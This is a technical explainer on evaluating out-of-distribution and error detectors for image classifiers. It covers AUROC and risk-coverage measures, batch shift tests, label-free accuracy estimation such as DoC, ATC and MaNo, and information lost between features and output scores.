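Two detectors with the same AUROC can miss very different shares of OOD inputs at the same ID acceptance rate. Suppose detector A scores 80% of OOD inputs below every ID input and the other 20% above every ID input, while detector B scores all OOD inputs above the lowest fifth of ID inputs and below the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, A lets through 20% of OOD inputs and B lets through all of them. But if the operator can tolerate flagging a fifth of ID inputs, B catches every OOD input, while A still misses 20%.

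FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the point on the curve where the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is 20% for A and 100% for B. In the seven-image example it is one third, because accepting at least 95% of the four ID images means accepting all four. The name can be ambiguous, because if OOD inputs are the positives, FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold flags 95% of OOD inputs. It would then be 100% for A and 20% for B, reversing their order. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

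Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, which makes benchmark results easier to compare but says little about how often an alarm will be right. Suppose a detector has an FPR@95 of 60%, and one input in every thousand is OOD. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are OOD and 999,000 are ID. The detector catches 40% of the OOD inputs, or 400, and wrongly flags 5% of the ID inputs, or 49,950. The share of alarms that are right is

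$$\frac{400}{400 + 49{,}950} \approx 0.8\%.$$

Even with a better score that caught all 1,000 OOD inputs at this threshold, only 2% of the detector's alarms would be right, because the 49,950 false alarms would remain. For half the alarms to be right while still catching 400 OOD inputs, the detector could flag only 400 of the 999,000 ID inputs, or 0.04%. The part of the ROC curve up to that false positive rate is so narrow that it has almost no effect on the AUROC. If one input in ten were OOD, however, 47% of the original detector's alarms would be right.

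Whether 0.8% is acceptable depends on the costs. If a person checks every flagged input, the operator pays for 50,350 checks to catch 400 OOD inputs, or about 126 checks per OOD input. This might be worthwhile if the system screens for a rare danger, but probably not if it sorts holiday photos. Benchmarks seldom include such costs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, for example, say their comparison did not fully explore cost-sensitive thresholds.

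### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Many operators care less about where an input came from than about whether the classifier's label is right. Detecting OOD inputs and detecting errors are different tasks, and the correct response to an input can depend on which one the detector is for:

| Input | Classifier's label | To detect OOD inputs | To detect errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat from the ID test set | Cat | Accept | Accept |
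| Cat from the ID test set | Dog | Accept | Flag |
| Blurred cat | Cat | Flag, if blur counts as OOD | Accept |
| Airplane, a new class | Cat | Flag | Flag |

Jaeger and colleagues point out that most papers on OOD detection for classifiers present it as a way to catch the classifier's failures, but then test whether a score can separate two datasets. Such a test rewards a score for accepting an ID cat image that the classifier has mislabelled, even though the detector was supposed to prevent that kind of mistake. For tests with new classes, they remove the ID images that the classifier gets wrong, so that flagging one neither helps nor hurts a score's result. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do the same and test error detection separately.

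Papers use AUROC for both tasks. In error detection, it is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence than a random incorrect one. Jaeger and colleagues write this version as $\text{AUROC}_f$, with *f* for failure. In the earlier example, suppose the classifier mislabelled the ID image that has a confidence of 0.9. The three correct predictions have confidences of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, and only the first exceeds 0.9, so $\text{AUROC}_f$ is 0.33. The same confidences still separate ID from OOD images with an AUROC of 0.83.

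Unlike the OOD version, $\text{AUROC}_f$ groups inputs by whether the classifier got them right, so a training method that makes the classifier worse can improve $\text{AUROC}_f$ if the additional errors are easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues found that ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, had a better $\text{AUROC}_f$ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than the MSP from Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions over many runs with random units switched off. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, by about two points on CIFAR-100, and a measure that counted both accuracy and error detection favoured dropout.

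### Risk and coverage

That measure comes from *selective classification*, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{accepted errors}}{\text{accepted inputs}}$$

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold, and the area under it is the AURC, where lower is better. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces the curve to work by El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010, and describes a trade-off in which rejecting more inputs reduces the risk. This trade-off holds only if errors tend to have low confidence. In the example with an error at 0.9, the risk rises from 1/4 to 1/2 when the model answers only the two ID images with the highest confidence instead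 of all four.

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure for error detection because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ranking. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, a group that includes three of the four researchers behind the 2022 study, argued that it gives too much weight to the most confident errors. They replaced selective risk with *generalised risk*, which divides by all inputs instead of the accepted ones:

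$$\text{generalised risk} = \frac{\text{accepted errors}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

The area under this curve is the AUGRC. The four ID images show the difference. Exactly one prediction is wrong in each row, and straight lines join the points of each curve:

| Confidence of the wrong prediction | $\text{AUROC}_f$ | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (highest) | 0 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
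| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 (lowest) | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

As the error moves down the ranking, AUGRC falls in equal steps, but more than half of AURC's total fall comes from the first step. AURC's extra weight on the most confident errors grows with the size of the test set. Among 10,000 predictions, the most confident error adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error halfway down the ranking, and twice as much to AUGRC.

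For a classifier with accuracy $a$, Traub and colleagues derive

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

The first term is the penalty for giving errors higher confidence than correct predictions, and the second is what remains when the ranking is perfect. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking therefore always improves AUGRC, but not necessarily AURC. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a method with higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. A few very confident errors out of 446 caused the reversal, and their images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the dataset.

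This is a good argument against AURC as a general summary, but very confident errors matter to someone who plans to accept only the most confident quarter of predictions. Traub and colleagues themselves consider selective risk suitable for judging a system at a fixed threshold. Both areas average over thresholds that nobody would use, as AUROC does, but they also depend on how common errors are in the test. Jaeger and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test with house numbers had 26,032 OOD images and at most 9,000 ID images, so its AURC does not indicate the risk in a system where one input in a thousand is OOD.

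### How MSP compares with newer methods at detecting errors

In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues compared MSP with methods from several research fields on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subclasses and new classes. They concluded that none of these methods beat MSP across this whole range. On photographs from wildlife cameras, for example, the AURC of a convolutional network was 0.062 with MSP, 0.090 with the maximum logit and 0.143 with ConfidNet. The main exception was new classes, especially those from very different datasets, where methods designed for OOD detection did best.

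Their "softmax baseline" included the dropout version as well as plain MSP, and plain MSP sometimes did clearly worse than other methods. On tissue slides from the same hospitals as the training data, plain MSP's AURC was 0.010, twice that of ConfidNet, although results on this dataset varied a lot between training runs. Traub and colleagues repeated the comparison with AUGRC in 2024. The three best methods changed on five of six datasets, but no method consistently beat MSP.

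Work from 2026 largely agrees. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that softmax-based scores lead at detecting ID errors for both convolutional networks and transformers, while other scores often lead at detecting OOD inputs. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested error detection on ImageNet networks under 77 shifts, mostly image corruptions. These are the average values of $\text{AUROC}_f$, in per cent:

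| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.37 | 85.31 | 83.18 |
| Maximum logit | 80.16 | 80.83 | 78.54 |
| Generalised entropy | 79.93 | 81.49 | 80.27 |
| Energy | 77.39 | 76.01 | 67.46 |
| CANARY | 85.45 | 85.76 | 84.06 |

Energy can beat MSP at OOD detection, but here it performs worst of the scores on all three networks. One likely reason is that energy can be nearly the same for a confident prediction and a tie between two classes, while MSP is much lower for the tie. Uncertainty about the label is directly related to whether the label is wrong, but only indirectly to whether the input is OOD.

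CANARY, Shin and Kim's own method, combines MSP with a measure of how unusual part of the feature vector is for the predicted class. It matched or beat MSP in 379 of 385 combinations of network and shift, and tended to help most where MSP was weakest. This is evidence that the features contain some information about errors that MSP lacks, although the average gain in the table is less than one point. Detectors that used the features without MSP did worse than MSP. CANARY can't catch an error when the features look typical of the wrong class.

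A system that has to catch both errors and OOD inputs could use a different score for each. Li, Sha and colleagues accept a prediction only if its MSP passes one threshold and an OOD score passes another. On ImageNet images mixed with far-OOD images, adding a feature-distance score to MSP lowered the AURC from 0.098 to 0.077. With near-OOD images, the AURC fell only from 0.241 to 0.226. These gains are overstated because the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage was chosen on the test data, so adding a second score could never make the measured AURC worse.

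Their experiment with handwritten digits gives a more realistic estimate, because it reuses the thresholds from CIFAR-10. The second score was ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the logits. F1 was 24.4% with MSP alone, 24.9% with ReAct alone and 26.0% with both. With the best thresholds for the digits, the two scores together would have reached 31.9%. Reusing the CIFAR-10 thresholds therefore lowered F1 by 5.9 points, while adding ReAct to MSP raised it by 1.6.

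## Detecting shift in a batch and estimating accuracy without labels

A batch can reveal a change that no single image could. Suppose 10% of a classifier's ID images get a confidence below 0.6. One such image is weak evidence of a change. But if 150 of the next 1,000 images fall below 0.6, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because unchanged data would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 9.5. An operator with a batch can test whether the data has changed and estimate the classifier's current accuracy, but a clear answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the other.

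### Testing the softmax outputs for shift

A *two-sample test* measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of running such tests on images. Their best method runs the classifier on held-out ID images and on the new batch, then compares the two sets of softmax probabilities one class at a time. For each class, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

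$$Z = \sup_z |F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)|,$$

where $F(z)$ is the share of images whose probability for that class is at most $z$. If 30% of the old images and 45% of the new ones give cat a probability of at most 0.1, and no other cut-off produces a larger gap, then $Z = 0.15$. Ten classes mean ten tests and ten chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so the procedure reports a shift only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

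Rabanser and colleagues applied noise, rotations, adversarial changes, missing classes and other shifts to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They ran the tests on the softmax probabilities, on raw pixels and on several compressed versions of the images. These are the shares of shifts detected for different numbers of new images:

| What the test compared | Numbers per CIFAR-10 image | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
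|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3,072 | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Principal components | 32 | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 32 | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Softmax probabilities | 10 | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted label only | 1 | 22% | 46% | 57% |

Using fewer dimensions helps partly because it requires fewer tests. With 1,000 images in each sample and ten tests, a gap of about 7.7 percentage points is significant under the standard large-sample formula. With 3,072 tests, the significance level for each test falls to 0.000016, and the gap has to reach 10.8 points. Tests that compare all dimensions jointly also lose power as dimensions are added, because random variation between images hides a small systematic difference.

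This can't be the whole explanation, because 32 principal components did no better than raw pixels. The classifier also combines thousands of pixels into a few numbers that respond to objects, so a small change across many pixels can produce a large change in one probability. Too much compression makes detection worse, as the results for the predicted label show. The results also depend on the choice of test. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares all dimensions jointly, detected only 50% of shifts at 1,000 images when applied to the softmax probabilities, against 55% for raw pixels and 61% for the untrained autoencoder.

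The comparison did not include the classifier's own features, so it can't show whether outputs are better than features. It does show that discarding information can help a test if most of the discarded information is noise.

A detected shift may also be harmless. In one experiment, a classifier was trained on photographs of objects taken from one half of a full rotation, and the new batch showed the same objects from the other half. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

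### Shifts that barely change the outputs

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared outputs and features directly. It tested the softmax probabilities class by class, as above, and applied MMD to features compressed to 32 dimensions. The outputs were much better than the features for detecting a change in the share of patients with a disease. This makes sense because more patients with pneumonia should mean more high probabilities of pneumonia.

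The features detected changes in the scanner or the mix of patients more often than the outputs did. With 250 mammography exams, the outputs detected 25% of scanner changes, while the features of every trained encoder, including the classifier's own, detected at least 80%. On chest X-rays, the outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the balance of men and women. A classifier can give both groups similar probabilities of pneumonia even though their X-rays look different.

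The scanner result is good evidence that features can keep information that outputs lose, although the two tests also used different statistics. The gender result is more complicated because the classifier's own features also did poorly. Encoders trained without labels detected 85% of these changes on average with 250 images, so the classifier had lost some of the information before its feature layer, probably because its encoder was trained to diagnose disease and this information was of little use for that.

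Feature tests do not always detect covariate shift better than output tests. Roschewitz and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark on retinal images in which output tests beat MMD tests. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) found that features at most layers of a vision transformer separated ImageNet from new classes better than from altered or re-collected images of the same classes. Combining the two kinds of test seems safest when the type of shift is unknown. With 1,000 images, a combination of softmax outputs and label-free features detected almost every shift that Roschewitz and colleagues tried more than 80% of the time.

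### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest accuracy estimate is the *average confidence* (AC), the mean MSP over the new batch. It would be correct if the network were perfectly calibrated on that batch, but networks are usually overconfident even without a shift. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-class classifier had an average confidence of 98.1% on 1,000 ID images but an accuracy of 92.4%.

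Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed correcting for this with the *difference of confidences* (DoC). Writing $S$ for labelled ID data and $T$ for the new batch, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}_T = \text{Acc}_S - (\text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_T).$$

If average confidence falls by nine points, the estimated accuracy also falls by nine points.

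*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which counts the images above a confidence threshold $t$ instead of averaging their confidences. ATC chooses $t$ so that the share of ID images above it equals the accuracy on those images. It then estimates accuracy on the new batch as the share of that batch's images above $t$.

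Suppose a classifier gets eight of these ten ID images right, and then receives ten new images without labels:

| | Confidences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.62 | 0.89 |
| New | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.61, 0.50 | 0.80 |

Average confidence gives an estimate of 80%. DoC gives 80 − (89 − 80) = 71%. For ATC, a threshold of 0.80 leaves eight ID images above it. Five of the new images exceed that threshold, so the estimate is 50%. ATC gives the lowest estimate because the confidence of several images dropped from just above the threshold to just below it.

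ATC can put its threshold on entropy instead of MSP, and the entropy version of DoC is the *difference of average entropy* (DoE). DoE is in nats rather than percentage points, so Guillory and colleagues used labelled examples of other shifts to fit a regression that converts it into a change in accuracy. They also fitted one for DoC.

The regressions were trained on artificial corruptions of ImageNet and tested on natural shifts such as sketches, video frames and re-collected photographs. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 points. Average confidence reduced this to 9.2 points, DoE to 7.5, DoC without regression to 7.2 and DoC with regression to 5.0. DoC did better than DoE here even though it uses only the largest probability and entropy uses all of them.

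Garg and colleagues compared the versions that need no labelled examples of other shifts. These are the average errors in percentage points for a DenseNet, after temperature scaling on ID data:

| Data and shift | AC | DoC | ATC (MSP) | ATC (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
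| Living-17, familiar subclasses | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subclasses | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 | 11.4 |

Living-17 groups ImageNet's animals into 17 broad classes. The images in the last row show kinds of animal that were missing from training but still belong to one of the 17 classes. ATC is still the best method there, but its error of 11 to 15 points is too large for many purposes.

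### Confident errors and new classes

The formulas show when each method fails. Subtracting the true accuracy from the DoC estimate gives

$$\widehat{\text{Acc}}_T - \text{Acc}_T = (\text{AC}_T - \text{Acc}_T) - (\text{AC}_S - \text{Acc}_S),$$

which is the change in overconfidence between the old data and the new. DoC is correct if the network is as overconfident on the new batch as it was on the ID data. If a shift makes the network wrong more often without lowering its confidence, DoC misses the whole loss of accuracy.

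ATC's error is the share of images that the network misclassifies with confidence above the threshold, minus the share it classifies correctly with confidence below it. ATC sets the threshold so that these shares are equal on the ID data. Its estimate stays accurate on shifted data if the shares remain equal there, even when confidence separates right from wrong predictions imperfectly. Additional confident errors raise the first share, so ATC overestimates accuracy unless the second share rises by the same amount.

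ImageNet-A is an extreme case because its creators selected unaltered photographs that an ImageNet classifier got wrong. DoC's accuracy estimates on it were off by 39 points on average, compared with 48 for estimates based on average confidence.

New classes cause a similar problem. Suppose a batch has 800 images from known classes, of which the classifier labels 640 correctly and 640 score above ATC's threshold. The other 200 show new classes, so the classifier mislabels all of them, but 100 of these images still score above the threshold. ATC estimates an accuracy of 74%, while the true accuracy is 64%. These methods generally assume that the new batch contains only known classes.

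DoC can also misestimate accuracy when the proportions of the known classes change. Suppose a network is 2 points overconfident when it predicts a common class and 20 points overconfident when it predicts a rare one. If 95% of its ID predictions are the common class, the overall correction is 2.9 points. In a batch where the predictions are split evenly, the network is overconfident by 11 points, so DoC's estimate is 8.1 points too high. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses a separate correction for each predicted class, which would remove this error if the overconfidence within each class stays the same.

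### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier under every kind of shift. Unlabelled data can show how often each kind of image occurs, but not how often each label is correct for that kind.

A simplified medical example makes this concrete. A classifier diagnoses a disease whenever an X-ray has a certain shadow. In the original data, half the patients are ill, and the shadow appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The classifier's accuracy is therefore 80%. At a new hospital, only 36% of X-rays have the shadow. Two explanations fit:

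- The disease is rarer but looks the same. With 10% of patients ill, the shadow would appear in 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36% of X-rays. The classifier is right for 90% of ill and 70% of healthy patients, so its accuracy is 72%.
- The shadow is rarer but means the same. In the original data, 75% of patients with the shadow were ill and 87.5% of those without it were healthy. Accuracy is now 0.36 × 75% + 0.64 × 87.5% = 83%.

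The unlabelled X-rays are identical in both cases, so any method must give the same estimate for both. More X-rays wouldn't help, and neither would the features, because they are computed from the same images. The operator has to know something about the cause of the shift or label some of the new data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on these estimates still mostly relies on strong assumptions about where the change comes from.

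### Estimates from the features

The features could still improve estimates for the shifts that occur in practice, but the distance between a new batch's features and the training features can be a misleading measure. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports two corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 with almost the same Fréchet distance from the training features, 223.4 and 224.0. A ResNet-50's accuracy was 61% on the first and 47% on the second. A shift may move the features a long way in a direction that hardly affects the labels, or a short way across a boundary between classes.

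They proposed measuring how far apart the classes are within the new batch. Their *dispersion score* groups the images by predicted label, finds the average feature vector $\mu_j$ of each group and compares it with the average $\bar\mu$ of the whole batch:

$$\log \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} m_j \lVert \bar\mu - \mu_j \rVert^2}{K-1},$$

where $m_j$ is the number of images in group $j$. Suppose there are two groups of 50 images and a single feature, with group averages of 2 and −2. The score is log 400 = 5.99. If blurring moves the averages to 0.5 and −0.5, it falls to log 25 = 3.22. How tightly the images cluster within each group turned out to be almost unrelated to accuracy.

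Researchers must fit a line to labelled examples of other shifts to convert the dispersion score into an accuracy. They therefore judge such scores by $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy between test sets that a straight line explains. On corrupted Tiny ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, $R^2$ was 0.977 for dispersion, 0.670 for average confidence and 0.651 for entropy. The feature-based dispersion score did much better than the other two, but it also needs the predicted labels, and grouping the features without them worked less well.

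The advantage did not carry over to natural shifts. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, a group with the same first author, tested the score on datasets whose images come in different styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. These are the values of $R^2$, averaged over three networks:

| Score | Computed from | CIFAR-10, corruptions | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
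| Average confidence | Outputs | 0.916 | 0.437 | 0.768 | 0.671 |
| ATC | Outputs | 0.926 | 0.486 | 0.480 | 0.507 |
| Fréchet distance | Features | 0.874 | 0.548 | 0.601 | 0.678 |
| Dispersion | Features and predicted labels | 0.972 | 0.338 | 0.431 | 0.069 |
| Nuclear norm | Outputs | 0.995 | 0.609 | 0.730 | 0.805 |
| MaNo | Outputs | 0.996 | 0.891 | 0.854 | 0.899 |

Dispersion is nearly the best score on corruptions but the worst on all three style datasets. Fréchet distance does better than dispersion on the style datasets and roughly matches average confidence on DomainNet. MaNo, the best score on all four datasets, uses only the logits. When the network's predictions on a batch are uncertain, MaNo replaces the exponential in softmax with $1 + \ell + \ell^2/2$, which reduces the influence of errors in large logits. It then raises the normalised outputs to the fourth power, averages them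 and takes the fourth root. MaNo did much better than average confidence using the same logits, so average confidence did badly on these datasets largely because of how it summarised the logits.

The *nuclear norm* uses information that averaging a score over images discards. The softmax outputs form a table with one row per image and one column per class, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, rescaled so that its maximum is 1. For 100 images and two classes, confident predictions split evenly between cat and dog give 1. If the network confidently calls every image a cat, the nuclear norm falls to 0.71, while average confidence stays at 1. This difference helps because a shift often makes a network heavily overpredict a few classes.

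In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve output-based estimates on corrupted, re-collected and restyled images. The average $R^2$ was 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.891 for ATC, 0.863 for average confidence and 0.851 for entropy. However, the nuclear norm also falls when a batch really consists mostly of one class, such as cats. It became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one, while average confidence and DoC still tracked accuracy.

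Features from a different network may add more than the classifier's own. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on the model under evaluation become unreliable when the shift biases its predictions, and uses a separate foundation model for guidance. The label-free encoders that detected changes in the mix of patients had the same advantage, because they were not trained to ignore information irrelevant to the diagnosis.

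## What is lost between the features and the score

A classifier's features go through up to four reductions: the last layer, softmax (which the energy score skips), the formula for the score and, in some applications, an average over a dataset. At each step, different inputs can end up with the same result, and no later step can separate them. This harms a detector only if familiar and unfamiliar inputs differed in the information that was lost.

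### Directions that change no logit

With the class weights $w_k$ as the rows of a matrix $W$, the logits are $\ell = Wz + b$. The *null space* of $W$ is the set of vectors $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Adding any multiple of such a vector to the features leaves every logit unchanged:

$$W(z + \lambda v) + b = Wz + \lambda Wv + b = Wz + b$$

Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) point out in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* that infinitely many inputs to a layer can share one output.

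In a two-class classifier with class vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and no added constants, the features (4, 1, 0) give the logits 4 and 1. The features (4, 1, 9) give the same logits, because both classes give the third feature zero weight. Both inputs therefore have an MSP of 0.95, an entropy of 0.19 and a log-sum-exp of 4.05. But if the third feature was close to 0 for every training image, (4, 1, 9) is far from anything in the training data, and a simple distance measured in feature space would show this.

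Any feature vector splits into a part that determines the logits and a perpendicular part in the null space. For example, (4, 1, 9) splits into (4, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 9). *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls the information in the second part class-agnostic. Several feature-based detectors measure this second part directly.

The null space of the final layer's weight matrix $W$ has $N - \text{rank}(W)$ dimensions, where $N$ is the number of features. The rank cannot exceed the number of classes $C$, so at least $N - C$ independent directions change no logit. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, which leaves at least 1,048 such directions. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 features and ten classes, has at least 502.

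When a network has more classes than features and its last layer has full rank, the layer's null space contains only the zero vector, so the logits determine the features exactly. With two features and the class vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), for example, the features (4, 1) give the logits (4, 1, −5), and the first two logits are the features. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has 768 features, fewer than the number of ImageNet classes, and language models usually have far more outputs than features because their outputs cover a whole vocabulary. When the logits determine the features, both contain the same information, so any advantage of a feature-based score must come from how it uses that information.

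Even with full rank, a difference in the features can be hard to detect in the logits. If the first class in the three-feature example had a weight of 0.001 instead of 0 on the third feature, raising that feature from 0 to 9 would change only that class's logit, by 0.009. The logits would still contain the difference, but ordinary variation between images would hide it from most scores.

### What softmax and the score remove

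Softmax removes any amount shared by all the logits, so moving the features along (1, 1, 0) in the three-feature example changes the logits but not the probabilities. Doubling the logits from (4, 1) to (8, 2) doubles their norm and raises MSP from 0.95 to 0.998, so Wang and colleagues aren't quite right when they write that softmax discards the norm.

In a trained network, softmax may remove very little. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, derived the arrangement of class vectors that minimises a regularised version of the usual training loss. All $C$ vectors have the same length, the constants $b_k$ are zero, and the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is $-1/(C-1)$. For vectors of length $c$, the squared length of their sum is

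$$\Big\lVert \sum_k w_k \Big\rVert^2 = C c^2 + C(C-1)\,c^2 \cdot \frac{-1}{C-1} = 0,$$

so the vectors add up to zero. The logits of every image then average exactly zero, and their common level tells a detector nothing that the gaps between them don't.

The class vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) also add up to zero, so it is possible to undo the softmax. The logits (4, 1, −5) give probabilities whose logarithms are −0.05, −3.05 and −9.05. Subtracting their average, −4.05, restores 4, 1 and −5. A detector with access to all the probabilities could therefore compute the energy score. Pearce and colleagues found that real networks match the ideal arrangement reasonably well, though less closely when there are many related classes. To the extent that a network matches it, the difference between energy and MSP comes from MSP keeping only the largest probability rather than from the softmax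 itself.

The largest reduction is often from many probabilities to a single score. The table shows how many independent directions in feature space each step removes when the score is MSP. These counts are correct if the last layer has full rank and, for networks with fewer features than classes, if no direction raises all the logits equally.

| Network and training data | Features | Classes | Removed by last layer | Removed by softmax | Removed by MSP | Left |
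|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | 502 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 512 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 511 | 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | 1,048 | 1 | 998 | 1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 768 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 767 | 1 |

If the class vectors of the CIFAR-10 network or the ResNet-50 add up to zero, the last layer removes one more direction and softmax removes none, so the total stays the same.

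The last column would also be 1 for a feature-based score. The distance from the average training feature reduces 2,048 numbers to one, as MSP does, and two images on opposite sides of that average can have the same distance. Counting dimensions therefore shows which differences cannot affect an output-based score, but it can't show that a feature-based score will do better. That depends on which differences affect each score and whether unfamiliar images differ from the training images in those ways.

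### Averaging over a dataset

Averaging a score over inputs to get one marker for a network discards how the score varies between inputs. A network with an MSP of 0.80 on every image has the same average MSP as one with 0.99 on half its images and 0.61 on the rest.

Two networks can also have features that differ only in the null space of the final layer. Suppose one network maps every cat to the features (4, 1, 0), while another maps tabby cats to (4, 1, 9) and black cats to (4, 1, −9). Both networks give every cat the same logits, so no average, variance or other statistic of these logits can distinguish the networks. But a linear probe trained to separate tabby cats from black ones would be perfectly accurate on the second network's features and do no better than chance on the first's. A marker that measures how far each class spreads out in feature space would also differ between the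 two networks.

This is the clearest case for the claim by Chou and colleagues that output-based markers discard too much. It shows that this loss can happen, but not how often it explains a failed forecast. Their geometric markers are also single numbers, so they too discard nearly everything about the features. If they forecast better, it must be because they keep something more relevant to the new task.

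### The data-processing inequality

Let $D$ be the source of an input, either ID or OOD, and let $x$, $z$, $\ell$, $p$ and $s$ be its image, features, logits, probabilities and score. The network computes each of these from the one before:

$$D \to x \to z \to \ell \to p \to s$$

By the *data-processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory, no such step can add information about the source:

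$$I(D; x) \ge I(D; z) \ge I(D; \ell) \ge I(D; p) \ge I(D; s)$$

The mutual information $I(D; z)$ measures how much knowing $z$ reduces uncertainty about $D$, and is zero when the two are independent.

A version about error rates is more useful for detection. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, use it to study data privacy, but it holds for any two distributions $P$ and $Q$. Write $T(P, Q)(\alpha)$ for the smallest share of inputs from $Q$ that a test can miss while wrongly flagging at most a share $\alpha$ of inputs from $P$. If $\text{Proc}$ is any processing step, then at every $\alpha$

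$$T(\text{Proc}(P), \text{Proc}(Q)) \ge T(P, Q).$$

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of ID and OOD features, and let the processing step be the last layer. At any false-alarm rate, the best possible detector on the features misses no more OOD inputs than the best possible detector on the logits, because a detector that has the features can compute the logits from them and apply the same rule. The best feature detector's ROC curve is therefore never lower, so its AUROC is at least as high.

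By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector flags an input when the likelihood ratio $q(z)/p(z)$ is high, where $q$ and $p$ are the probability densities of OOD and ID features. The last layer costs this detector nothing if the ratio is the same for all features that share the same logits. In the three-feature example, suppose all ID inputs have the features (4, 1, 0):

| Features of OOD inputs | Logits of OOD inputs | Best AUROC from features | Best AUROC from logits |
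|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 1, 9) | (4, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (4, 1, 0) | (4, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last layer loses something useful only in the middle case.

### Why a practical feature score can be worse

The guarantee applies to the best detector, which depends on the distribution $q(z)$ of OOD features. An engineer with only ID data doesn't know $q(z)$ and has to choose a generic score, such as a distance. Feature directions that don't help distinguish OOD from ID inputs can then make detection much worse.

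Suppose a network has 512 features that vary independently for ID images, each with a standard deviation of 1. For OOD images, the features vary in the same way, but their average is shifted by 3 along one direction. A detector that measures features only along this direction has an AUROC of 0.98. One that uses the distance from the ID average in all 512 dimensions has an AUROC of about 0.58, because random variation in the other 511 dimensions obscures most of the shift's effect.

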